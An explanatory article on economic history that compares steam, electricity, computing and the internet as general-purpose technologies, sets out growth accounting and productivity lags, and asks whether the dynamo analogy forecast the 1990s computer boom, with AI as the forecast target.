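# How well have comparisons with steam, electricity, computing and the internet forecast the impact of new technologies, and do they fit AI?

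## What is a general-purpose technology, and how does a comparison with one become a forecast?

A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors using it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and many lists include the internet. Economists often abbreviate the term to GPT, which is easily confused with the artificial intelligence (AI) models of that name. People often predict a newer invention's effect on economic growth by comparing it with one of these technologies. For example, they might reason that because electricity took about forty years to speed up American productivity growth, the computer may need about as long. Predicting a new technology's effects from the timing, size or shape of an earlier one's is called forecasting by analogy. Economists made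 such forecasts about computers in the 1990s and make them about AI today.

### The three criteria

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argued that a few key technologies drive whole eras of growth and share three characteristics. These technologies are pervasive, meaning that many sectors use them as inputs, and they have room to improve. They also have "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, call this last property "innovation spawning".

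Electricity easily meets all three criteria. Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked electricity's share of horsepower in fifteen branches of American manufacturing up to 1954 and found that all of them adopted it at about the same time. Power also became cheaper at an increasing rate. The economic historian Paul David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that its real price fell 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. Electricity also led to further inventions. Putting a motor on each machine let engineers remove the shafts and belts that had carried power through the factory and redesign the layout of the whole building. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, add the electric arc furnace for scrap steel and the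 production of hydrogen by electrolysis.

Studies disagree about whether the railway is a general-purpose technology in its own right. Baily and colleagues, adapting an earlier list, count it as one of sixteen, from the domestication of plants to the internet. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, treats it as an offshoot of steam. The railway improved considerably after it was introduced, and by Crafts's figures British railways raised their own efficiency by 3.5 per cent a year between 1850 and 1870. It was also pervasive, since most industries sent goods by rail, though they used it only for transport. The evidence that it spawned innovation is weaker. Crafts, drawing on earlier studies, reports that railways had little influence on where British industry settled, because Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. He also reports that the wider gains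 in efficiency were negligible before 1850, though perhaps larger afterwards.

Whether railways count as part of steam matters for any comparison with it. Railways supply 0.26 of the 0.38 percentage points a year that Crafts attributes to steam at its peak, so leaving them out reduces the figure to 0.12.

Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each of the three properties to some degree, and that a general-purpose technology therefore cannot differ in kind from the rest. They still use the criteria to rank technologies against one another. That is reasonable, but it sets no threshold for calling a technology general-purpose. This is most a problem in a technology's early years, when nobody can yet observe how far it will spread.

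### Measuring what one technology adds

The effects at issue are mostly effects on labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more or better equipment, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise because the economy gets more out of the same labour and capital, and the name for growth of that sort is growth in total factor productivity, or TFP. Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists calculate it as what remains of output growth after they subtract the growth of labour and capital:

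$$\frac{\Delta A}{A}=\frac{\Delta Y}{Y}-s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K}-s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *A* total factor productivity, and *s* is the share of income that goes to capital or to labour. This method, called growth accounting, uses income shares as weights because, in competitive markets, a factor's earnings reflect what it adds to output. If capital earns 30 per cent of income and grows by 5 per cent, it accounts for 1.5 percentage points of output growth.

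To isolate one technology, the accountant separates its capital from all other capital, and separates the industry that makes it from all other industries:

*contribution to output growth = (share of income earned by the technology's capital × growth of that capital) + (TFP growth in the industry that makes it × that industry's weight in output)*

The part before the plus sign measures the contribution from using the technology, and the part after it measures the contribution from making it. The calculation for labour productivity uses the growth of the technology's capital per hour worked.

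Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimate the income share by assuming that every kind of capital earns the same net return after depreciation and changes in its price. For a personal computer in 1997, that net return was about 4 per cent. Adding 30 per cent for depreciation and 34 per cent for the fall in computer prices gives a gross return of 68 per cent a year. A stock of these computers worth 1 per cent of a year's output would therefore have an income share of 0.68 per cent.

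David reports Daniel Sichel's figures, calculated this way, for the United States between 1987 and 1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of income and its stock grew by about 17 per cent a year, which gives 0.15 percentage points of growth. Software earned 0.7 per cent and grew by 15 per cent, which gives a little over 0.10. Together they added about 0.26 points a year, at a time when output in the business economy was growing at around 3 per cent. Both stocks were doubling every four or five years, but they added little because their shares of income were so small. With a share of 5 per cent, the same growth in hardware would have added 0.85 points. Much of the long wait for any new technology to affect growth occurs because its stock has to become large before its rapid growth adds much to the total.

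Sichel's calculation covers only the use of computers, but making them can matter as much. In the figures that Crafts takes from Oliner and Sichel's later work, American production of information and communication technology contributed 0.41 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1991–95, and use of the technology contributed 0.46 points. The producers accounted for only 1.9 per cent of output, which implies that their total factor productivity grew by more than 20 per cent a year.

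These results help explain a famous remark by Robert Solow, the economist who pioneered growth accounting, who wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth had slowed in many countries, including Japan, during what everybody felt was a technological revolution, and this combination became known as the productivity paradox (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014, *Return of the Solow Paradox?*). *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several explanations, one of which is that computers were only a small part of output and the capital stock. Sichel's arithmetic supports this explanation. David accepts that it may be valid but objects that it doesn't explain the larger slowdown in TFP growth, which by his estimates fell from 1.45 per cent a year in 1929–66 to 0.04 per cent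 in 1966–89.

Growth accounting has limits that matter when it is used to judge a forecast. Crafts points out that it cannot establish how much faster productivity grew because of a technology, since without computers firms would have bought something else. It also misses gains that spill over to firms that did not pay for them. Its estimates also depend on the conventions used. For the late 1990s, Oliner and Sichel put the annual contribution of computer hardware to American output growth at about 0.6 percentage points. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who counted the services of owner-occupied houses in output and assumed that new machines take a year to become productive, got 0.36. Michael Kiley, who counted the disruption of installing computers against their contribution, got a negative number. Since these measurements differ by several tenths of a point, it would be unfair to expect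 a forecast of a technology's impact to be accurate to one tenth.

### Four claims and a clock

A comparison with an earlier technology can support separate forecasts of the direction, timing, size and duration of a new technology's effect on productivity growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau forecast all four when they argued that electricity and information technology are so alike as general-purpose technologies that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century should exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. Their forecast gives a direction (up), a time (the half-century from 2000), a size (any growth above the earlier rate) and a duration (several decades).

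Most forecasts are less specific. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, compares AI with steam, electricity and computing. He expects the gains to require time and a reorganisation of the economy. He says they may come faster than those of earlier technologies, if computing is a guide, and may fall short of the most optimistic projections. The article offers something to check on direction and timing, little on size, and nothing on duration.

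The claim forecasters most often leave out is how long a technology's effect on growth will last. Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Better lighting made work quicker and safer, but once every workplace had it, the extra growth stopped and output per hour stayed at its new, higher level. The dynamo kept prompting new products and new ways of organising factories, so one rise in output per hour overlapped with the next. Two technologies can therefore have the same effect over ten years but very different effects over forty.

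To make any of the four claims precise, a forecaster has to choose a date when the earlier technology arrived and a matching date for the new one. The choice most clearly affects the claim about timing. The surge in American manufacturing productivity that David links to electric motors came in 1919–29. Electrification could have started in 1879, when Thomas Edison produced a working lamp, in 1882, when the Pearl Street power station opened in New York, or in 1894, around the time the Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant started up. Computing could have started in 1952, when a mainframe predicted the winner of the presidential election, or in 1971, with Intel's first microprocessor. Adding the lag between the start of electrification and the productivity surge to the start of computing gives the following dates for a computer boom.

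| Start of electrification | Years to 1919 | Boom, counting from 1952 | Boom, counting from 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879, Edison's lamp | 40 | 1992 | 2011 |
| 1882, Pearl Street | 37 | 1989 | 2008 |
| 1894, Niagara Falls | 25 | 1977 | 1996 |

The answers span 34 years even though they all use the same analogy. A comparison with steam widens the range further, because Crafts estimates the lag for steam at about 80 years from James Watt's engine. Counted from 1971, that lag would put the boom at about 2051.

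In the table, pairing 1894 with 1971 puts the computing boom in 1996, very close to the actual pickup in American productivity growth at the end of 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau have a principled reason for that pairing, because they start each era in the year when the technology reaches 1 per cent diffusion in the median sector, measured by its share of horsepower or capital. But they published the rule in 2005, about a decade after the pickup. When David matched up periods in the two histories, he started electrification in 1876–81 and computing with the microprocessor. That would put the boom at around 2011, though he drew no such date from it and warned others against doing so.

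Even the direction of the forecast depends on the time horizon. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that productivity growth in both eras was lower than in the decades just before the technology arrived. A comparison with electricity therefore points to slower growth over the first fifteen years but faster growth over forty. The forecast size of the effect also depends on the horizon, because an average over 1894–1929 combines the slow early years with the boom of the 1920s.

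### What counts as a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it was published before anyone could know the outcome. Its direction, timing, size and duration are each marked right or wrong if the forecast includes them, so a forecast without a date gets no score for timing. Separate scores prevent a correct guess about direction, which has only two possibilities, from hiding a date that was fifteen years off.

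This excludes explanations offered afterwards, such as Sichel's small-share argument and Crafts's 2003 suggestion that the true paradox was how much people had expected of computers. Both may be correct, but someone who already knows when the boom came can choose a start date that fits, and the table above lists many possible dates.

Warnings against judging a technology too early are a subtler case. Around 1990 David used the history of the dynamo to suggest that it was too soon to be disappointed with the computer. Ten years later he insisted that this was different from predicting a surge and implied nothing about how fast computers would spread. His logic was right, because such a warning is compatible with a boom in 1995, a boom in 2015 or no boom at all. It may have been good advice, but events cannot refute it, so it deserves no credit as a forecast when a boom arrives.

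In the same paper, David does forecast that the slow TFP growth of the previous two decades was unlikely to persist. He gives the direction of the change but no date. The forecast also came late, since he was writing in January 2000 and noted that labour productivity had been growing faster since 1997. When part of an outcome has already happened, only what the forecaster expected of later years can count as a forecast.

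## What did steam, electricity, computing and the internet do to productivity, and when?

Productivity growth rose in the country that led in using each technology (Britain for steam, the United States for the others), usually decades after the technology arrived. The increases were smaller than the technologies' reputations suggest. In its best twenty years, steam added about 0.4 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. Computing made the largest contribution, adding about 1.8 points to the American rate for a few years around 2000. The table gives two plausible arrival dates for each technology and the number of years from each date to the start of the rise in productivity growth.

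| Technology | Earlier arrival date and lag | Later arrival date and lag | Productivity surge | Contribution to annual growth at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1769, Watt's patent: 81 years | 1830, first major railway: 20 years | 1850–70 | 0.41 points |
| Electricity (US) | 1882, Pearl Street power station: 37 years | 1894, 1 per cent of power in the median industry: 25 years | 1919–29 | 0.98 points (disputed) |
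| Computing (US) | 1952, mainframe predicts an election: 43 years | 1971, first microprocessor: 24 years | 1995–2004 | 1.79 points (1996–2001) |
| Internet (US) | 1969, first link of the ARPANET, its forerunner: 26 years | 1991, World Wide Web opens to the public: 4 years | Same as computing | Counted within computing |

The sizes come from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. His *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) took the growth accounting that Oliner and Sichel had developed for computers and applied it to steam and electricity, and he refined the steam figures in later papers. The electricity figure is a contribution to output growth and the others are contributions to labour productivity growth, but this changes the comparison by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

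### Steam

Steam contributed very little to British growth during the classic Industrial Revolution of the late eighteenth century. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but thirty years later Britain had only about 35,000 horsepower of steam, compared with 120,000 of water power. Steam drew level with water in 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1760–1800, 0.02 in 1800–30, 0.20 in 1830–50, 0.38 in 1850–70 and 0.21 in 1870–1910. The published version of the study includes steamships, which raises the estimates for the last two periods to 0.41 and 0.31. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann, whose work Crafts draws on, estimated that without Watt's engine British national income in 1800 would have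 been only about 0.1 per cent lower.

Crafts's calculation for 1870 to 1910 shows why his estimates of steam's contribution to growth are so small. He measures technical progress in steam power by the fall in its cost per unit. A horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, at 1900 prices. Multiplying the £3.9 saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts adds 0.09 points for growth in the stock of engines, weighted by their small share of income, and gets 0.14 points a year for stationary engines.

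The main reason for the delay was that early engines used too much coal. Thomas Newcomen's engines, which British mines used before Watt's, burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's burned 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. Watt's engine worked at low pressure, and higher pressure required stronger, more reliable boilers. Cornish tin mines adopted high-pressure steam early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. In Lancashire, where coal was cheap and mills needed dependable power, high pressure didn't pay until engineers developed the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. The annual cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire mill, in the money of the day, was £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8.0 by 1870.

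Water power remained cheaper for most users for a long time, so steam stayed confined to a few industries. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all British steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any. At sea, a steamship in 1870 could travel about 3,500 miles before its coal took up too much cargo space. By the 1890s, more efficient engines had made steam voyages to the Far East worthwhile.

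Railways took much less time to affect productivity. The first major line, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in British railways equalled 30 per cent of GDP. Railways supplied 0.16 of steam's 0.20 points in 1830–50. A forecaster could therefore draw two very different lessons from steam, because the stationary engine took eighty years to have much effect, while railways, which arrived after engineers had already improved the engine, took about twenty.

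These estimates leave out gains that spilled over to other industries. To test how much that could matter, Crafts credited steam with all the TFP growth in the cotton, wool and iron industries between 1780 and 1860, or 0.22 points a year. Adding this to his 2001 estimate of 0.26 points for 1830–60 puts steam's contribution at less than 0.5 points a year. Computing contributed about 0.7 points a year even in 1974–90, before its boom. Steam still mattered a good deal to Britain because the whole economy was growing slowly, so the 0.26 points made up nearly a quarter of the growth in GDP per person.

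### Electricity and the redesign of the factory

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a main shaft, and overhead shafts and belts carried the motion to every machine. Engineers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them and brace the walls to hold the shafts and belts. They often had to stop the whole plant to alter one department.

Electrification changed this in stages. At first, many firms simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, as Jovanovic and Rousseau describe in textile mills around 1900. This saved some fuel but left the factory otherwise unchanged. In the next stage, group drive, a plant used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a set of related machines. In the last, unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so plants could remove the shafts and belts.

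David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, trace the productivity gains mainly to unit drive and the changes it allowed. Because power reached each machine by wire, a firm could build a light, single-storey factory and arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. Materials moved faster and with less doubling back, and a firm could rewire one department while the others kept working. These changes saved capital as well as labour, because the same building and machines produced more goods. Capital per unit of output fell in fifteen of seventeen major industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all seventeen between 1899 and 1909.

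In 1890 the median American manufacturing industry drew less than 1 per cent of its horsepower from electricity. Electricity's share of factory power had passed 50 per cent by 1919 and was nearly 80 per cent by 1929. David and Wright give two main reasons for the slow start. Scrapping a serviceable older factory full of shafts was rarely profitable, so firms added motors to their existing equipment. Purchased electricity was also expensive until 1914–17, when regional utilities under state regulation cut their rates substantially in real terms. Largely escaping regulation by town governments had helped those utilities build large central stations and extend their lines over wider territories. When investment in new plants picked up in the 1920s, firms could design them for unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine.

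TFP growth in American manufacturing then jumped from less than 1 per cent a year, its rate for about three decades, to more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Trend growth in labour productivity also rose, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 per cent in 1919–29, so the jump wasn't just a recovery from wartime disruption. TFP growth accelerated in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups. The gains were much smaller outside manufacturing. Over the decade TFP rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing, but by 22 per cent in the private economy as a whole and 14 per cent in farming.

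To estimate electricity's effect on the whole economy, Crafts had to work out how much of the manufacturing surge came from electric motors. He used an earlier comparison of industries by David and Wright, which found that those adopting unit drive more heavily had accelerated more. The comparison implied that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing TFP growth, or 0.7 points for the whole economy, since manufacturing was about 30 per cent of it. The other 0.3 points came from the growth of electrical equipment and power stations and from progress in making them. Averaged over 1899–1929, electricity's contribution falls to 0.56 points, and Crafts thinks even that is too high because he had to use 1925 capital shares for the whole period.

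### How much of the 1920s boom was electricity?

About 70 per cent of the electricity estimate thus depends on one comparison between industries. In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015) ran a similar comparison with better data, covering more industries and allowing for the rapid rise in workers' schooling, which earlier estimates had partly counted as TFP growth. They found that the spread of motors on individual machines added 1.26 points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s. That was about a third of the acceleration, whereas David had credited electricity with nearly half. After adding technical progress in the electrical machinery industry, they attribute 28 per cent of the decade's manufacturing TFP growth to electricity. If Crafts had used 1.26 instead of 2.4, his peak figure for the whole economy would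 have been between 0.6 and 0.7 points rather than 0.98.

Bakker and colleagues also dispute the kind of growth that took place. Arnold Harberger compared growth to yeast when one common cause raises every industry, and to mushrooms when unrelated improvements spring up in different places. David and Wright saw yeast-like growth in the 1920s, caused in large part by electricity. Bakker and colleagues measured how evenly industries shared in TFP growth, using a coefficient that is zero when every industry contributes in proportion to its size. For manufacturing in the 1920s it was a very even 0.18, but for the part due to electricity it was 0.30. Because the electrical part was less even than the total, it is unlikely to explain why growth was so widespread. They conclude that many separate improvements happened to occur at once.

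Their comparison between industries, though, detects electricity's effect only where productivity growth accelerated more in the industries that adopted motors faster. It would miss any gain that electrification gave equally to all industries, the kind of gain the yeast account predicts. The 28 per cent is therefore better read as a low estimate than as a refutation. The same weakness affects the higher estimates.

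Much of the disagreement is about which inventions to count as part of electrification. Ford's moving assembly line spread rapidly in the 1920s, as did machinery for handling materials and continuous chemical processing. David and Wright include these in electrification because they worked better with electric power and some of them depended on it. Counting them as separate inventions gives electricity a much smaller share of the productivity gains.

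David and Wright thought technology alone could not explain the boom. They stress that the First World War and then the laws of 1920 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and that real hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and workers changed jobs less often, which suited factories where one careless worker could hold up the line. They attribute the boom to these labour-market changes coinciding with electrification. If they are right, a later technology could spread as electricity did and still produce a smaller surge in productivity if the labour market did not change at the same time.

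Other countries provide a test of whether electricity reliably produces a boom. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compiled electricity consumption per manufacturing worker for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. American workers used about three times as much as European ones for most of the period up to 1938. Britain, France, Germany and Japan followed similar paths of adoption, reaching America's 1907 level in the early 1920s and its 1920 level in the mid-1930s. Their productivity paths were quite different:

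- British and Japanese manufacturing productivity accelerated across the whole period between the wars.
- French productivity grew about twice as fast in the 1920s as before 1911 and then stagnated in the 1930s.
- German growth was 2.1 per cent a year in 1886–1913 and 2.8 per cent in 1925–38, a difference too small, given how much growth varied between the wars, to be statistically significant.

Ristuccia and Solomou also examined 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Industries that raised their electricity use per worker faster had only slightly faster productivity growth, with a correlation of 0.22. This is weak evidence because it covers only five years in the middle of a depression, while the American gains took decades. The international comparison is stronger evidence. Wars, inflation and the Depression hit these countries differently and could have hidden a common effect of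 electricity, but a forecaster who used the American record as a guide would have been badly wrong about Germany. Britain also fits the American record poorly, because its productivity began to accelerate when its factories used far less electricity per worker than America's did. Ristuccia and Solomou take this to mean that the gains came faster than the theory of general-purpose technologies implies.

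Even for the United States, the improvement in the long-run trend appears to have been fairly mild. In several statistical trends fitted to manufacturing productivity from 1889 to 1941, much of the 1920s boom was part of a large swing that the 1930s partly reversed.

The economic historian Alexander Field, whose 2011 book Ristuccia and Solomou discuss, accepts that electricity boosted American manufacturing in the 1920s but argues that a broader set of innovations drove growth between the wars. He calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century, with gains in transport, utilities and retailing as well as factories. Bakker and colleagues reject that ranking. They estimate that TFP in the private economy grew by 1.87 per cent a year in 1929–41, against 2.00 per cent in 1948–60 and 2.23 per cent in 1960–73. But they agree with Field that growth had many sources. Wholesale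 and retail trade, railways and food contributed most to it between 1899 and 1941. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), their revised study, found that a few great inventions mattered in America but accounted for less of TFP growth than earlier ones had in Britain's industrial revolution.

The timing still supports the electricity story. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who had broader data than David and fifteen more years of it, concluded that he was right about the slow start and later surge. The revisions leave the date of the American surge unchanged but reduce electricity's share of it, and therefore the size of the boom a forecaster could expect from a similar technology.

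### Computing and the internet

American labour productivity growth has gone through four phases since the Second World War. Output per hour in the non-farm business sector grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1974 to 1995, according to figures Crafts takes from Oliner and Sichel. *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (Syverson, 2016) gives rates of 2.8 per cent for 1995–2004 and 1.3 per cent for 2005–15. Extending the last phase to 2019 raises its rate only to about 1.4 per cent. The computer boom therefore returned growth to about its 1947–73 rate for roughly nine years.

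Information technology accounts for much of the increase, but the share depends on the years chosen. Oliner and Sichel's figures divide growth as follows, in percentage points a year:

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of information technology | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Production of information technology | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

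On these numbers, information technology accounts for all of the acceleration up to 2001, since the rest of the economy contributed slightly less than before. Its share is smaller over the longer boom. Bakker and colleagues quote later estimates for 1995–2004, by David Byrne and others, that attribute 0.78 points of growth to the use of the technology and 0.72 to its production. The total of 1.50 is a little over half of growth in those years. It is about 0.8 points higher than the technology's average contribution in 1974–95, which would explain somewhat more than half of the rise in growth from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. This is only approximate, because it combines estimates made a decade apart. The rest of the rise may include gains that computers brought to the firms using them but that growth accounting could not trace to computers.

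The first column of the table shows that computing was already adding 0.68 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in 1974–90, before the surge. That was half of all labour productivity growth at the time and more than steam ever added. Growth was slow in those years because its other sources had weakened. A technology can therefore contribute a lot while overall growth is slow, and a forecaster who expects it to raise the overall growth rate is also assuming that the other sources will not weaken.

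Part of computing's lead over the older technologies comes from better measurement. American statisticians use hedonic price indexes for computers, which treat a faster machine at the same price as a price cut and so count better quality as extra output. No such indexes exist for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts compared American price figures with traditional British ones and concluded that the hedonic method raises computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points. Without that increase, computing's contribution before 1995 would be close to electricity's over 1899–1929 but still well above steam's.

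These growth accounts have no separate entry for the internet. They include its cables, routers and servers in communications equipment and computers, along with telephone exchanges and office machines that have little to do with it. The communications category gives a rough idea of how much the network's hardware could have added. In Crafts's figures, communications equipment earned 2 per cent of income in 1996–2000 and its stock grew by 7.9 per cent a year, which gives 0.16 percentage points of growth, up from 0.07 in 1991–95. Any effect of the internet on how firms bought, sold and organised their work would appear in the TFP of the industries that used it. Commercial use of the web and the productivity boom began at almost the same time, so the internet's effect cannot be separated in the aggregate figures from that of the cheaper and faster computers firms were buying then.

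Productivity growth also slowed outside America, falling between 1995–2004 and 2005–15 in 28 of the 29 other countries that Syverson examined. Economists disagree about why. Syverson notes that the gains from electrification and the internal combustion engine also came in two waves, with about a decade of slow growth between them, so the end of one surge does not show that a technology will produce no more gains.

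### Choosing the start date

*Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) compared steam, electrification and information technology and found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for all three. Few economic historians would disagree. The length of the lag depends on the start date, most of all for steam. Steam took 138 years to reach its surge if the count starts with Newcomen's engine of 1712, which pumped water from mines, but only 20 if it starts with the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester railway.

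Jovanovic and Rousseau date a technology's arrival to the year it reached 1 per cent diffusion in the median sector. For electricity, they ranked fifteen manufacturing industries by the electric share of their horsepower, and the median reached 1 per cent in 1894. For computing, they ranked 62 industries by the share of computers and software in their capital stock, and the median did so in 1971. They don't insist that 1 per cent is the right threshold, but it lets them apply one standard to both technologies.

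At 1 per cent, the two measures mark different stages of adoption. Electricity went on to supply nearly 80 per cent of factory horsepower, so at 1 per cent it had barely begun to spread. Computers and software could never reach a similar share of all capital, which includes buildings and every other kind of machine. By the late 1990s all information technology, including communications equipment, earned only about 6 per cent of income. Computing was therefore already a fair part of the way through its spread when it reached 1 per cent of the capital stock. A date that matched electricity's stage in 1894 would probably fall before 1971, which would lengthen computing's lag beyond 24 years.

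The rule would also give odd results for steam. Newcomen engines already supplied about 6 per cent of Britain's horsepower in 1760, nine years before Watt's patent, so a threshold applied to the whole country would date the start of the steam age to before 1760. A threshold applied to the median industry would give a much later date, because so few industries used steam.

The lag also depends on how the surge is dated. Steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked in 1850–70, but its largest proportional jump, from 0.02 to 0.20 percentage points, came in 1830–50. Dating the surge to 1830 instead of 1850 would shorten the lag after Watt's 1769 patent from 81 years to 61. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, productivity growth during electrification began to rise after 1915, four years before the start of the decade that David and Wright single out.

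Whether the productivity lag has shortened with each new technology depends on the dates chosen. With the dates that economic historians use most often (Watt's patent, the first power stations and the microprocessor), the lag is roughly 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 for computing. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the lag as substantial for steam and electricity but does not say the same of information technology. If computing instead starts with the mainframes of 1952, its lag is 43 years, longer than electricity's 37, and the lag shortens only between steam and electricity.

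## Did the comparison with the electric dynamo predict the computer productivity boom?

The dynamo comparison did not forecast the computer productivity boom. Paul David, who made the comparison famous, argued in 1990 that it was too early to write off the computer, but he denied that a boom had to follow. A forecast based on electricity's timeline would have had the boom starting between about 2005 and 2011, but it started at the end of 1995. In its first years it came mainly from cheaper chips, whereas David had traced the boom of the 1920s to redesigned factories.

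### The argument of 1990

David published *The Dynamo and the Computer* in the *American Economic Review* in May 1990. American productivity growth had been weak since 1973, firms were spending heavily on computers, and Solow had made his remark three years earlier. *Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989), a longer version of the argument, suggested that people in 1900 might have said dynamos were to be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

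His argument starts from the idea that the dynamo and the computer each sit at the centre of a network and do little by themselves. The dynamo needed wires, motors and factories laid out to suit them, and the computer needs software, trained staff and offices organised around it. Building all of that and making it work together takes decades.

David found no effect of electricity on manufacturing productivity before the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. By then, electric motors drove just over half of factory machinery. Until that point, much of the benefit had come as new or better goods, which price indexes measure badly.

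The last premise is that by about 1990 computers had spread as far as electric motors had by 1900. Figures published later support it. David reports that electricity supplied roughly 5 per cent of factory power in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that computers supplied 4.9 per cent of the services of all business equipment in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. Electricity had barely affected productivity at that stage either but eventually raised it, so weak growth in 1990 did not prove that computers had failed.

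This premise is also the easiest to attack, because computers' share of capital depends on what one counts. Triplett cites estimates that they made up 2 per cent of the capital stock, or 0.5 per cent if land and households' durable goods are included. A smaller share puts computers at an earlier stage, which strengthens the case for patience. But if computers were never going to make up half of the capital stock, a forecaster cannot use electricity's halfway mark to predict when the productivity gains would arrive.

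### Why the payoff comes late

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a delay, which David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, set out in full. In the simplest version, the old method costs 1 per unit of output and the new one costs 1 − *s*, so *s* is the fraction saved. If a share *D* of production uses the new method, average cost is 1 − *sD*. With input prices held constant, TFP (*A*) is the reciprocal of that cost, and it grows at the rate

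$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{s}{1-sD}\,\frac{dD}{dt}$$

Suppose that *D* follows the S-shaped logistic curve, on which *dD/dt* = *gD*(1 − *D*) and *g* sets the speed of adoption. TFP growth is then *gsD*(1 − *D*)/(1 − *sD*). Setting the derivative of this with respect to *D* to zero gives 1 − 2*D* + *sD*² = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

$$D^{*}=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-s}}{s}$$

*D*\* is about 0.54 for a technology that saves 30 per cent and about 0.61 for one that saves 60 per cent. The peak comes after the halfway mark because, although production switches over fastest at that point, average cost keeps falling, so each later switch saves a slightly larger fraction of it.

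Most of the delay is the time adoption takes. Electricity's share of American factory power rose from about 5 per cent in 1899 to about half in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929, which fits a logistic curve with a growth rate of *g* = 0.15. On that curve, adoption takes 32 years to go from 1 per cent to 54 per cent, and productivity growth peaks only about a year after adoption reaches half.

The formula also shows why early productivity statistics reveal so little. At 5 per cent adoption, a technology with a 30 per cent saving adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the industries that could use it, while a useless technology (*s* = 0) adds nothing. Growth accountants in the late 1990s disagreed by more than 0.2 points about the contribution of computers, so at that stage nobody could have told a future success from a permanent disappointment from productivity data alone.

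The simple formula does not explain why the boom of the 1920s was so abrupt. With the same numbers, it gives TFP growth of about 0.7 per cent a year in 1899–1919 and 1.1 per cent in 1919–29. Actual TFP growth in manufacturing jumped from less than 1 per cent a year to more than 5. David lets the new method improve as more firms gain experience with it, which makes the peak higher and later. He also thought the motors that mattered were the ones driving individual machines, which became dominant later than electric power as a whole. A forecaster who relied on the formula alone would still have expected a long, gentle rise.

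### The quarrel over prices

Triplett, a former chief economist of the American Bureau of Economic Analysis, doubted that electricity was a useful guide at all, mainly because its price had followed a different path. Computing power had become more than two thousand times cheaper in about 45 years, a fall of roughly 15 per cent a year, while by David's account electricity prices only began to fall in the fourth decade of electric power. The price of electric light fell by more than 85 per cent between 1883 and 1920, but better bulbs accounted for two-thirds of the drop.

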